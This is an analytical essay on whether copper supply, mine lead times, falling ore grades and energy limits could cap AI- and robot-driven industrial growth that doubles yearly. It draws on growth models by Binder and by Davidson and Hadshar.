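# Raw materials, energy and waste heat as limits on very fast industrial growth

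## How a physical limit can slow exponential growth

Industrial growth is an increase in how many goods, machines and buildings an economy can make in a year. It requires ore, and energy to turn the ore into useful things. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. Over the past 75 years the world economy has grown 14-fold and its energy use six-fold, according to the *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, an annual survey by the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry. The economy's growth works out to about 3.5 percent a year, or one doubling every twenty years.

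Some researchers think that AI and robots could cut industry's doubling time to about a year. The physical objection is that the Earth holds only so much copper, receives only so much sunlight and can shed only so much heat. Whether these limits would prevent very fast growth or only end it after a while depends on what kind of limits they are and how large each is compared with what industry uses today.

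### Why growth might speed up

Labour currently limits physical production, since a second car factory is of little use without people to staff it. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and that most investment goes on replacing worn-out equipment. If robots could do all physical work, factories could make the workers too, and growth would depend on how quickly the whole stock of mines, power plants, factories and robots could duplicate itself. The upper bound is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes, called the Von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann.

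In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimated the starting speed in two ways. The first uses US manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital. This suggests a doubling in two years, which they shortened to a year or less by assuming that very capable AI managers would raise productivity two- to fourfold. The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. Working day and night at a good worker's pace, a robot would do about $240,000 of work a year and cost about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But new factories cost more than space in existing ones, and building them in a hurry costs even more. Including these costs raises the estimate to a year or two, and cheap AI labour in robot production brings it back to about one year. They call this a rough research note,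 and in one passage they give "a few years" instead.

Binder did the calculation in far more detail in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He started from US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, combined them with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and solved for the Von Neumann rate. He then added complications one at a time. The table gives his annual growth rates under "emergency" staffing, with every plant running day and night as in wartime but stopping for maintenance, and under a theoretical maximum with no stops.

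| Assumption added | Emergency staffing | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing replace labour, at a cost | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment takes 1 month to enter use, new structures 6 months | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These are continuous rates, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. The usual headline figures, from the fourth row, are 0.59 a year (doubling in 1.2 years) and 0.95 a year (doubling in about nine months). Both are calculated assuming that nobody consumes anything and that technology stops improving once robots and AI can do people's jobs. With consumption, the emergency case doubles in 2.2 years.

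The agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method. Binder's estimate is better, since it follows every input back through the supply chain, but it assumes that the economy's mix of products has already changed. Machinery makes up 17 percent of output in his fastest-growing economy, compared with 1 percent today. Starting from today's mix, Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. The energy assumption is also fairly generous. When he replaces fossil fuels entirely with solar panels and batteries at projected 2030 costs, the emergency rate falls to 0.45 a year, even before any construction delay.

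Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows that such growth is possible, but shows very little about how likely it is. That seems right, though the growth rates do indicate how quickly demand for metal and energy could rise if nothing ran short.

### The argument for a cap

The case that physical limits rule out growth of this kind rests on three premises:

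1. Growth in output needs matching growth in the flow of some material or of energy.
2. That flow cannot grow so fast, or cannot grow so far.
3. Nothing else can take its place.

All three have to hold for the same material at the same time. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) relies mainly on the link between output and materials. It argues that if companies release new products ever faster, more material passes through the economy, and efficiency savings lead people to use more, so total energy use still rises. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), argues that the world lacks enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to produce thirty times today's GDP, and adds that profound changes would have to happen. His remark counts against scaling up present methods but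 leaves open whether other materials could be used instead.

Energy use has long grown more slowly than the economy. In 2025 it rose 1.3 percent while world GDP rose 3.1 percent, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Over the 75 years covered by the Energy Institute's figures, each doubling of the economy came with about a 1.6-fold rise in energy use. If that ratio held, a thousandfold increase in energy supply would support nearly fifteen doublings of output, rather than the ten expected if energy use grew as fast as output.

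The link between economic growth and the use of materials and energy might not hold, though, because GDP counts haircuts and software along with steel, and much of it can grow without much extra material. Binder measures physical output, and the economy in his model consists largely of construction, machinery and metals. That sort of growth requires more materials and energy almost by definition, apart from whatever engineers can save by making lighter machines and wasting less heat.

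The speed at which people have opened mines and built power plants in the past shows how fast supply can expand, at least with human workers and ordinary incentives. Geological surveys and the physics of sunlight and heat show how far it can expand. Judging whether a replacement exists takes engineering evidence about whether the substitute works, how much weight it adds or performance it loses, and whether its own supply could grow at the same pace. Past shortages also give some guidance about substitutes.

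Caesium, a rare metal, is a case where some of the premises hold but another fails. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sketches a solar power system that engineers could copy very quickly. Its light-absorbing layer contains caesium, and 100 terawatts (TW) of capacity, about five times the rate at which the world now uses energy, would require 0.31 million tonnes of it. World reserves are at most 0.19 million tonnes. Demand would rise with every panel, and the known deposits would run out after a few doublings, but Binder does not expect this to stop growth, because designs without caesium should be possible.

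Energy is harder to replace because every physical process uses some. One source of energy can only be replaced by another, and using energy from any source produces waste heat. The argument for a cap is therefore strongest for energy and heat, and usually weaker for any single metal.

### Stocks, flows and lags

A stock is an amount that exists, such as the copper in the ground. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the copper mined in a year or the sunlight reaching the Earth in a second. Physical limits on growth come in three kinds.

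The rate at which a finite stock is used can keep rising as long as some of it remains. Growth that depends on the stock ends when it runs out, or earlier if what remains is too poor or too deep to be worth extracting. A capped flow doesn't run out, but it limits the rate of use. Sunlight, for example, will keep arriving at a nearly constant rate for billions of years, so an economy that runs on it can last indefinitely, but its energy use cannot grow past that rate. The heat that the Earth can radiate while staying at a tolerable temperature is also a capped flow.

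The remaining kind is a lag, the delay between the decision to expand supply and the arrival of the new supply. Its effect on growth is easy to work out in a simple model. Suppose an economy would grow at rate g without any delay, and now let every new machine enter service T years after the economy produces it. The machines that start work today come from the smaller economy of T years ago, so the actual growth rate r satisfies

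r = g × e^(−rT)

This equation has a positive solution for any delay. If g is 0.79 a year and the delay is two years, r is about 0.37, and the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.9 years. In Binder's full model, where a two-year delay applies only to buildings, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.49. Energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as its construction used, also slows growth without ending it.

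So a lag slows growth, while a finite stock or a capped flow ends it, but the difference can be hard to see in the early years. If new mines took ten years to open, companies that doubled their output every year would need about a thousand times as much metal before the first of those mines delivered any. Until then they would have to rely on existing mines, projects already under way and whatever metal they could save or replace, so the lag would act much like a ceiling. Copper supply is the obvious place to look for this effect.

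### Reserves and resources

Mining statistics give two figures for the size of a stock. Reserves are the part of known deposits that companies can mine profitably at present prices and with present methods. Resources are all the material in the ground that might one day be worth extracting, a larger and much less certain figure. For example, Binder lists world iodine reserves of 6.3 million tonnes and resources of at least 90,000 million tonnes, and notes that producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost if they had to.

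Dividing reserves by yearly use gives an unreliable estimate of how many years a material will last. The estimate tends to be too low because exploration adds to reserves, higher prices or better methods turn rock that was not worth mining into ore, and companies have little reason to spend money proving deposits they will not need for fifty years. But the calculation also assumes that use stays constant, and under fast growth this causes a far larger error in the other direction. A deposit equal to a hundred years of present use would last 46 years if use grew at 3 percent a year, and about six years if use doubled every year.

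### The time to reach a limit

Those figures come from one of two short formulas, both of which Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, derive for energy. Call present use D and the continuous growth rate r. After t years, use has grown to D × e^(rt). A capped flow binds when this equals the ceiling C, and solving for t gives

t = ln(C / D) / r

For a finite stock, what counts is everything taken from now until time t, which adds up to (D / r) × (e^(rt) − 1). Setting that equal to the stock R gives

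t = ln(1 + rR / D) / r

For energy, Nachtrieb and Smith take D to be 633 exajoules a year, a figure from the International Energy Agency. An exajoule is a billion billion joules, so this is an average rate of about 20 TW. The Energy Institute puts supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 19 TW. In an economy that doubles yearly, the difference would move the date of any ceiling by only about a month.

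A ceiling of 20,000 TW, or 20 petawatts, is a thousand times present energy use. The time to reach it is the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.9, divided by the growth rate. That gives 230 years at 3 percent a year and 23 years at 30 percent, the rate that several writers on AI use as the threshold for "explosive" growth. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the ceiling in ten years, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. The table compares this ceiling with three finite stocks, measured by how many years each would last at present use.

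| Limit | Years at 3 percent | Years at 30 percent | Years with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at 1,000 times present use | 230 | 23 | 10 |
| Stock worth 100 years of present use | 46 | 11 | 6 |
| Stock worth 1,000 years | 114 | 19 | 9 |
| Stock worth 10,000 years | 190 | 27 | 13 |

The size of the limit matters little in the right-hand column. A stock ten times larger allows three and a third more doublings, which take well over half a century at 3 percent growth but only a little over three years with yearly doubling. The most extreme case in Nachtrieb and Smith's paper is deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors might one day burn. They estimate that the oceans hold enough for 25 billion years of present energy use. By the stock formula, that supply would last 34 years if use doubled every year. Large errors in estimates of what the ground contains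 are common, but they would shift the end of very fast growth by only a few years.

Growth this fast also leaves little warning of a limit. An economy that doubles every year is at only about 3 percent of the limit five years before reaching it.

Both formulas assume that growth continues at full speed until it reaches the limit and then stops, which is unlikely. Ore gets poorer and energy gets more expensive well before either runs out, and Nachtrieb and Smith list rising energy prices among the things that would slow demand. An economy that slowed down along the way would reach the limit later, so the calculated dates are the earliest for a given starting rate.

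## How fast mines can open, with copper as the test

Copper carries electricity better than any metal except silver, and almost every motor, cable and transformer contains it. A new copper mine opens on average 17 years after geologists discover the deposit, a delay called the mine lead time. An industry that doubled every year would double 17 times in that period.

### How fast mining has grown

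World copper output rose from 495,000 tonnes in 1900 to 12.6 million tonnes in 1999, according to *U.S. Statistics for copper* from the US Geological Survey (USGS). In *Copper*, the latest USGS summary for the metal, Flanagan (2026) estimates that mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2025, the same as in 2024. Output has therefore doubled five and a half times in 125 years, growing about 3.1 percent a year. Iron ore output has grown at about the same pace since 1950, and aluminium output at about 5 percent a year.

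Output of battery metals has grown faster. Nickel output more than tripled between 2000 and 2024, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance. Lithium output outside the United States rose from 6,100 tonnes in 1994 to 290,000 tonnes in 2025, including a 31 percent rise in 2025 alone, according to the USGS's *Mineral commodity summaries 2026* (2026). The table shows the 2025 rise as 27 percent because it uses continuous rates.

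| Metal | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1900–2025 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| Copper, fastest decade starting from a record high | 1895–1905 | 7.5% | 9 years |
| Nickel | 2000–2024 | 5.0% | 14 years |
| Nickel | 2020–2024 | 9.8% | 7 years |
| Lithium | 1994–2025 | 12.5% | 5.6 years |
| Lithium | 2025 only | 27% | 2.6 years |

Copper output has sometimes risen faster than this, though never for long. It rose 56 percent between 1914 and 1917, when armies needed shells and telephone wire, and it more than doubled between 1921 and 1923. But in 1923 it was still below its wartime peak, so companies could meet much of the demand by reopening mines they had shut in the post-war slump.

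The recent surge in nickel came from Indonesia, which mined 2.6 million tonnes in 2025, two-thirds of the world total and 290,000 tonnes more than the year before, according to the USGS (2026). World output rose by only 190,000 tonnes, so production elsewhere shrank. Chinese investment was the main cause of the boom, according to the trade site Mining Technology's *Capacity additions to lift Indonesia's nickel supply in 2026* (2026). Permits mattered too. In July 2025 the government raised the amount of ore that Weda Bay, a big nickel mine, could dig that year from 32 to 42 million tonnes, Mining Technology reported. By 2026 the country was trying to cut output because a long glut had pushed prices down, according to S&P Global's *Indonesia's shifting policies drive market volatility* (2026).

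Something similar happened with lithium. Demand grew by about 25 percent a year over two years, but oversupply still weakened prices, and lithium companies cut their investment by around 40 percent in 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in its *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*. In both cases miners expanded faster than buyers wanted. The growth rates in the table therefore reflect demand more than how fast miners could have expanded, and are better read as a lower bound on what is possible. But they come from small industries. Copper mines produce about 80 times as much metal as lithium mines, and nobody has ever had to expand copper mining at 27 percent a year.

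### What fills the 17 years

*Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), by the financial data company S&P Global, breaks down the average lead time for 214 mines discovered since 1983. Exploration, engineering studies, environmental reviews and lawsuits took 12.2 years. Companies spent another 2.6 years deciding whether to build, and construction took 2.3 years.

Lead times seem to be getting longer. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, found an average of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s. An update, *From Discovery to Delay* (2026), covers 232 projects. The 203 operating mines took 14 years on average, while the 29 that have completed feasibility studies but not opened will have taken nearly 30 by the time they open. Some of the apparent rise comes from the choice of sample. The update includes only mines discovered since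 1990, so any that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years. Permits also contribute to the rise. Manalo found that permit problems were the main reason for delays at mines due to open from 2026 on.

Geology explains part of the 12 years that exploration and studies take. Copper ore is poorer and more spread out than the ore of most metals, so companies have to drill more holes to learn how much a deposit holds, and they use the results from one set of holes to decide where to drill the next. But this stage doesn't take much longer for copper (12.4 years) than for gold (11.9) or nickel (11), according to S&P Global.

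The country makes a much bigger difference. S&P Global (2024) put the average lead time, including projects that have not yet opened, at almost 29 years in the United States and 34 in Zambia. The same research gave 27 years for Canada and 20 for Australia, according to *U.S. Develops Mines Incredibly Slowly* by the National Association of Manufacturers, a US trade group. Geology also differs between countries, but law and politics probably explain more of the nine-year gap between the United States and Australia.

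Two projects show how this happens. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona lies under land that Native American tribes consider sacred. Its owners had hoped to start production in 2030, 35 years after the discovery, but now expect to start in the mid-2030s. In Ecuador, the government revoked the Loma Larga gold project's environmental licence four months after granting it, because farmers and Indigenous groups protested about the risk to their water. Permits aren't a physical limit, and a government that badly wanted copper could issue them in weeks. But people who live near a deposit might object more strongly if companies wanted to open hundreds of mines at once.

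Money partly explains the 2.6 years before the decision to build. S&P Global calculated that only about 60 percent of the capacity in planned copper projects would be profitable at the average 2025 price of $9,500 a tonne. By mid-2026 the price had risen to around $13,500. In an economy very short of metal, companies would have little reason to wait for a better price.

Robots could do most of the physical work in the remaining parts, but the published figures don't separate the time spent on drilling and engineering from the time spent on the legal process, so they don't show how many of the 12 years robots would save. Halving construction time would take little more than a year off the total. Some mines would still be slow to open. Resolution's ore is a kilometre underground, and its owners will need longer than usual to reach it even after they have every permit.

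The headline rates in Binder's growth model assume that new structures enter use after six months on average, but copper mines now take more than four times as long to build. Mines are a small part of all structures, so this may not change his average much, but a shortage of one essential metal could hold up the other sectors too.

The automation that mining companies already use has had modest effects. Rio Tinto estimates that each driverless truck at its iron ore mines in Western Australia's Pilbara region works about 700 hours a year more than a truck with a driver and cuts loading and hauling costs by about 15 percent. If every copper mine raised its output by 15 percent, world output would rise by about a fifth of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. These trucks also improve existing mines, whereas the long delay comes before a mine opens. AI-assisted exploration aims at that earlier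 stage. Venture investors are putting more money into it, according to the IEA, but their spending doesn't show that it speeds up discovery.

### A market that is already tight

The world used almost 28 million tonnes of refined copper in 2025. That is about 5 million tonnes more than mines produced, and scrap supplied most of the difference.

S&P Global expects copper demand to reach 42 million tonnes by 2040. Power grids, renewable energy, batteries and electric vehicles account for half of the increase, buildings, appliances and other long-standing uses for over a third, and data centres for only a tenth. A data centre built to train AI models uses about 44 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so a 230-megawatt site needs around 10,000 tonnes. At late-2025 prices, that copper would cost $115 million, out of a total cost of about $3 billion for the site. Doubling the copper price would add only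 4 percent to the total, which suggests that AI companies could easily outbid other buyers.

Humanoid robots could use about 1.6 million tonnes of copper a year by 2040, or 6 percent of what the world uses now, according to an S&P Global estimate reported in the news article *AI to boost copper demand 50% by 2040*.

S&P Global expects copper mine output to peak at 27 million tonnes in 2030 and fall to 22 million by 2040, as old mines run down. Scrap would supply another 10 million, leaving supply about 10 million tonnes short of demand. Fifteen companies supported the study, including Google, the commodity trader Trafigura and miners such as BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan. S&P Global says the analysis is entirely its own, but most of the backers would gain from the quicker permits the study recommends.

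In a scenario based on existing government policies, the IEA expects copper demand to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, half of S&P Global's figure, as the trade site Mining.com reported in *Acid test* (2026). The IEA still expects mines to produce about 25 percent less than the world needs in 2035. Its estimate the year before was 30 percent, and the gap has narrowed mostly because of new projects in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. So the expectation of a shortfall doesn't depend on the miners' sponsorship or on optimism about AI.

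The gap in both forecasts measures how much adjustment is needed beyond the projects that analysts can already see, not 10 million tonnes of orders that will go unfilled in 2040. Prices would rise until companies opened more mines or buyers used less copper, perhaps by switching to aluminium.

Even existing mines can be hard to keep running. Accidents and other disruptions removed 1.5 million tonnes of copper output in 2025, over 6 percent of the total, according to *Acid test*. A deadly mudflow hit the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, and floods cut production at Kamoa-Kakula in Congo. In 2026 the conflict in the Middle East disrupted trade in sulphur, which chemical plants turn into the acid that dissolves copper out of some ores. More than 15 percent of newly mined copper depends on that process. If mining expanded rapidly, supplies of acid, trucks, power and water would have to keep pace.

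All this strain comes from slow growth. S&P Global's forecast works out to 2.7 percent a year, and the IEA's to about 1.5 percent.

### Doubling the copper in use

People had mined about 600 million tonnes of copper by 2015, according to Flanagan. Another ten years at 20 to 23 million tonnes a year brings the total to roughly 800 million. Most of that copper is still in buildings, machines and cables (the in-use stock).

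If industry and its copper both doubled in a year, mines would have to supply about 800 million tonnes in that year, or 35 times their present output. That would take 1,600 mines each producing 500,000 tonnes a year. Ordinary economic growth would require 78 new mines of that size by 2050, according to the University of Michigan's *Can we mine enough copper to develop the world?*. The International Energy Forum, an organisation of energy ministries, found that on current trends the world will mine 115 percent more copper in 30 years than in all of history until now. A one-year doubling would require most of that copper in a single year.

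The figure of 35 is probably too high for an industrial explosion. If a third of the copper ever mined is no longer in use, the multiple falls to 23. An economy run by robots also wouldn't need to double its kitchen taps and house wiring. In the United States, building construction takes 42 percent of copper products and consumer goods another 10 percent, according to Flanagan. If the worldwide stock were divided similarly and only the rest had to double, mines would need to produce about 17 times as much as today, rather than 35. But a fast-growing economy would need more machinery and power equipment for each unit of output, which use a lot of copper.

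The jump is so large because the copper stock now grows slowly. Mines add about 3 percent to it each year, before subtracting the copper that people throw away. To add 100 percent a year, mine output would first have to become about 35 times larger relative to the stock, so copper mining would start a little over five doublings behind other industries. After that one-time increase, mine output would have to double each year, just as output in other industries would.

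### Can companies build the mines in advance?

Some people who discuss an industrial explosion think it is pointless to calculate how fast robots could copy themselves, because the metal would arrive far too late. In an online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, a critic argued that robot factories cannot make more factories "out of thin air", and that cheap robots would raise demand for raw materials and make prices soar. The critic wrote that opening a mine takes over a decade of exploration and studies, then nearly two years of planning and permits, then more than two and a half years of construction.

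Davidson replied that the doubling time can be short even if mines are slow to build. If a mine takes three years to build and the number of robots doubles every year, the robots can start eight times as many mines at once and have them ready three years later. They would need to put a larger share of their effort into mining, but Davidson thought this manageable because mines cost much less than the rest of industry's equipment. He also asked how much of the delay comes from bureaucracy, and how much faster the work could go if robots did it day and night with ten times the budget.

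The reply is correct that a delay doesn't limit how many mines open in a year, because builders can work on many at the same time. But they need to plan for an economy much larger than the present one. The table shows how many times larger the economy will be when a mine opens than when the company commits to it.

| Time until the mine opens | 3 percent growth | 30 percent growth | Yearly doubling |
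|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.03 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 years | 1.1 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 5 years | 1.2 | 4.5 | 32 |
| 17 years | 1.7 | 160 | 131,000 |

Long lead times do little harm at present because an economy growing 3 percent a year will be only 1.7 times larger in 17 years. If the economy doubled every year, a three-year delay would be difficult but perhaps manageable. A 17-year delay would be unworkable, since today's industry can't build mines for an economy 131,000 times its size. Davidson and the critic therefore disagree about which delay matters. Davidson's argument works for construction, but only if companies can skip or greatly shorten the years before construction begins.

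A three-year wait for new mines would slow growth much less than the same wait for every new machine, because mines are a small part of the economy. Binder estimated that if metal mining needed two to three times as much equipment as it does today, growth would fall by only about 0.02 a year. This supports Davidson's point about cost, although an eightfold commitment is much larger than the increase Binder considered.

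The figures below track copper over the first few years, in millions of tonnes. They start with 800 million tonnes in use and ignore losses. In the steady case, mine output doubles every year. In the delayed case, no new capacity opens for three years, and then Davidson's eightfold expansion arrives all at once.

| Year | Output, steady case | Stock at year's end | Output, delayed case | Stock at year's end |
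|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 823 | 23 | 823 |
| 2 | 46 | 869 | 23 | 846 |
| 3 | 92 | 961 | 23 | 869 |
| 4 | 184 | 1,145 | 184 | 1,053 |
| 5 | 368 | 1,513 | 368 | 1,421 |
| 6 | 736 | 2,249 | 736 | 2,157 |

The stock passes 1,600 million tonnes early in the sixth year in both cases. The three-year wait delays this by only a few weeks, because mines start from such a low level that their first doublings add little. The low starting point causes the larger delay. Even if mining capacity doubles every year from the beginning, the first doubling of the copper stock takes about five years. The second takes about a year and a half, and later ones close to a year. Binder likewise expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. An economy could grow faster than its copper stock for a while by taking copper from consumer uses or by using less in each machine, but probably not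 for five doublings.

Someone would also have to pay for Davidson's eightfold expansion well before there is any demand for the extra metal. A company that starts building for an economy eight times larger will go bankrupt if growth stops at twice today's size. Mining companies recently lost money this way on lithium and nickel, where they overshot demand by far less. They would need either great confidence in the forecast or a government guarantee to buy the metal. If they waited for high prices before committing, as they often do, the delay would start later and cost more.

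The world's smelting capacity, now about 29 million tonnes of copper a year, would also have to grow more than sixfold to handle the fourth year's output. Factories that now make cars would have to make excavators, grinding mills and pumps. Robots that can do any physical work could do all this, but it would take up part of the early growth, and the new smelters would themselves need power and copper.

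The hardest requirement is a supply of explored deposits. Opening all the new and expanded mines that S&P Global ranked by cost would add about 11 million tonnes a year by 2035, raising today's output by half. For the rest of an eightfold expansion, companies would have to build much bigger mines on known deposits or turn to less-studied sites. Discoveries have also become rarer. Of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years, only 5 percent were found in the last decade, according to *Acid test*, though this may partly reflect low spending on exploration.

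Flanagan puts world copper reserves at 980 million tonnes, over 40 years of present output. In the steady case, mines would use up that amount during the sixth year, less than three years after the first eightfold expansion. Exploration would therefore have to begin at the same time as construction, on thousands of sites at once, and finish in about five years instead of twelve. More drilling robots would help by testing many deposits in parallel. Much of what they found would be ore that companies now leave in the ground because it contains too little copper.

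## Falling ore grades and the energy cost of metals

Ore grade is the share of mined rock, by mass, that is the desired metal. Estimates of the average grade at copper mines today range from about 0.5 to 0.8 percent, so producing a tonne of copper takes about 125 to 200 tonnes of ore. In 1900 the average was about 2 percent, so it took about 50 tonnes. An economy that doubled its copper output every year would quickly use up the better deposits and then have to mine even lower-grade ore.

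### Why poorer ore costs more

Miners blast and haul the ore, along with the waste rock that covers it. Machines crush the ore and grind it to a fine powder, which frees tiny grains of copper mineral from the rock around them. The powder goes into tanks of water and chemicals, where the copper minerals stick to air bubbles and float to the top, forming a concentrate of about 30 percent copper. A smelter turns this into nearly pure metal, and a last step using electricity removes most of the remaining impurities.

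Halving the ore grade doubles the rock a mine must handle for each kilogram of copper, which doubles the work of every step up to the concentrate. The grade doesn't affect later steps, because the smelter receives the same concentrate either way. *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs* (Koppelaar and Koppelaar, 2016) reports figures that Marsden (2008) derived from eight mines of the US company Freeport-McMoRan. The figures are in megajoules per kilogram of copper, and the totals use the middle of the range for grinding.

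| Stage | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 6.3 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| Crushing | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Grinding | 6.4–10.6 | 11.9–21.1 | 23.9–42.2 |
| Flotation, regrinding and waste disposal | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Smelting | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Refining | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Total | 35 | 53 | 89 |

Halving the ore grade from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raises the total energy needed to produce the metal by about half, and halving it again to 0.25 percent raises the total by two-thirds. Smelting and refining use half of the energy at 1 percent but only a fifth at 0.25 percent, so each further halving comes closer to doubling the total.

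In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses the simplest version of this rule, in which the energy and equipment needed for mining and milling vary as 1/grade. He includes equipment because a mine that handles twice as much rock needs about twice as many trucks and mills. He chose this version partly because one study found a weaker effect of grade and another found a stronger one.

*Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion* (Fizaine and Court, 2015) reports the weaker effect. It compares 34 metals and finds that the energy needed to produce a tonne varies as the ore grade to the power −0.6, so halving the grade adds 52 percent. But this exponent describes differences between metals, such as gold and iron, and is weak evidence for how the energy needed to produce one metal changes as its ore gets poorer. For copper alone, the paper gives an exponent of −0.857, based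 on earlier work by Norgate and Jahanshahi, so halving the grade adds 81 percent. Both increases cover the whole supply chain, including smelting, so they should be lower than the increase for mining and milling alone.

Koppelaar and Koppelaar collected 191 energy figures for mining and milling alone from 28 copper operations and compared them with the grade and depth of each mine. For mines that grind and float their ore, energy use rose exponentially with 1/grade, which is much faster than in proportion to 1/grade. At a depth of 300 metres, their formula for surface mines gives 52 megajoules per kilogram of copper with 0.5 percent ore, 95 with 0.4 percent and 255 with 0.3 percent. For underground mines it gives 60, 127 and 447. Energy use could well rise faster than the amount of rock, because poorer ore often needs finer grinding.

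But the figures for 0.3 percent are probably much too high. No mine in the sample that made only concentrate used more than about 105 megajoules per kilogram. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 255 megajoules would cost $7, more than a kilogram of copper sold for in 2015. Yet the Highland Valley mine in Canada was processing 0.30 percent ore in 2012, according to the International Copper Association. Marsden estimates that even 0.25 percent ore needs only 63 to 81 megajoules up to the concentrate stage. Binder's rule therefore seems reasonable down to about that grade.

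Some mines avoid fine grinding by heap leaching, which involves trickling acid through heaps of crushed ore and recovering the copper from the liquid. Koppelaar and Koppelaar found no significant link between ore grade and energy use at these mines, but they didn't count the energy used to make the acid. Norgate and Jahanshahi counted such inputs, and they estimate that heap leaching uses 103 megajoules per kilogram of copper at an ore grade of 1 percent and 179 at 0.5 percent.

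### Depletion or better technology

*Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining* (Calvo, Mudd, Valero and colleagues, 2016) uses company reports to track ore grades and energy use. At Chilean copper mines, the average grade fell 25 percent between 2003 and 2013, while energy use rose 46 percent. With a quarter less copper in the ore, the mines had to process a third more ore for each tonne of metal. They also produced more copper, which explains part of the rise in energy use.

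Falling ore grades look like evidence that the good ore is running out. Companies tend to mine the richest and most accessible deposits first, and Fizaine and Court cite an extreme case in Australia, where the average copper grade fell from nearly 23 percent in the mid-nineteenth century to less than 2 percent in 2006. The opposing view is that grades fell because flotation, bigger machines and acid leaching made it profitable to mine lower-grade rock that earlier companies had ignored.

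Prices help to show which of the two forces has been stronger. Copper became cheaper over the twentieth century, which suggests that depletion was the weaker one. Koppelaar and Koppelaar put the US price, in 2013 dollars, at about $8,000 a tonne in the early 1900s and $2,350 in 1999, even though the average grade had fallen from 2 to 0.8 percent. The later evidence is less reassuring, because the price had quadrupled by 2011 while grades kept falling, but fast-growing demand could also have caused that increase.

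Another explanation for the Chilean figures is that the mines are ageing. Mines usually process their better ore early to recover construction costs, so the average grade of a group of mines falls as they age, even if new deposits are as good as ever. The copper grade at Highland Valley, for example, fell from 0.47 percent in 1988 to 0.30 percent in 2012.

A falling grade is therefore poor evidence of scarcity, but technology might not keep up during very fast growth. Miners had a century to adapt to a two- to fourfold fall in grade. With yearly doubling, they might have to cope with another fall of that size in under a decade. AI might speed up the research, but Binder's calculation assumes no improvement in technology.

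### The least energy a metal can take

Better technology can reduce the energy needed to produce a metal only down to a fixed minimum. Iron ore, for example, is iron combined with oxygen, and separating them takes at least this minimum whatever the method. Chemists calculate it as the difference in Gibbs free energy between the raw materials and the product. Gibbs free energy is the part of a substance's energy that can do useful work at a given temperature and pressure.

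Making iron from ore takes at least about 7 megajoules of energy per kilogram, and making aluminium takes at least about 29. Aluminium smelters use around 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, or 54 megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that. An economy that makes ten times as much steel will therefore need at least five times as much energy to make it. Fizaine and Court estimate that steel already takes about 6.5 percent of the world's primary energy, aluminium 1.8 percent, and all metals together about 10 percent. Other estimates for all metals are nearer 7 percent.

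Most copper ore is a sulphide, and when its sulphur reacts with oxygen it releases more energy than it takes to free the metal, so the theoretical minimum energy needed to extract the copper is below zero. In practice, producing copper from ore that contains 0.5 percent copper takes around 53 megajoules per kilogram of metal, and two-thirds of that goes on digging, grinding and sorting rock. In principle engineers could save nearly all of it, but they would need a way to get the mineral grains out without breaking up the surrounding rock.

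Ore grade affects the energy cost of copper much more than that of iron or aluminium, because most of the energy used to produce iron and aluminium drives chemical reactions that need the same energy whether the ore is rich or poor.

### The mineralogical barrier

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that the 1/grade rule must fail for scarce metals once the ore becomes poor enough. As Binder explains the argument, copper occurs in the Earth's crust in two forms. In ore, at grades from roughly 0.1 percent up, it forms its own minerals. In ordinary rock, which contains a few thousandths of a percent copper, single copper atoms replace other atoms inside common silicate minerals. Skinner thought that little rock had grades between these two ranges.

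Grinding and flotation work only on separate grains of copper mineral. To extract copper atoms locked inside silicates, a plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically, and the energy per tonne of metal would jump by an estimated factor of 100 to 1,000. Skinner's mineralogical barrier is the grade at which this jump occurs. For copper, it is thought to be near 0.1 percent. The barrier also applies to nickel, zinc, lead, tin, gold and silver.

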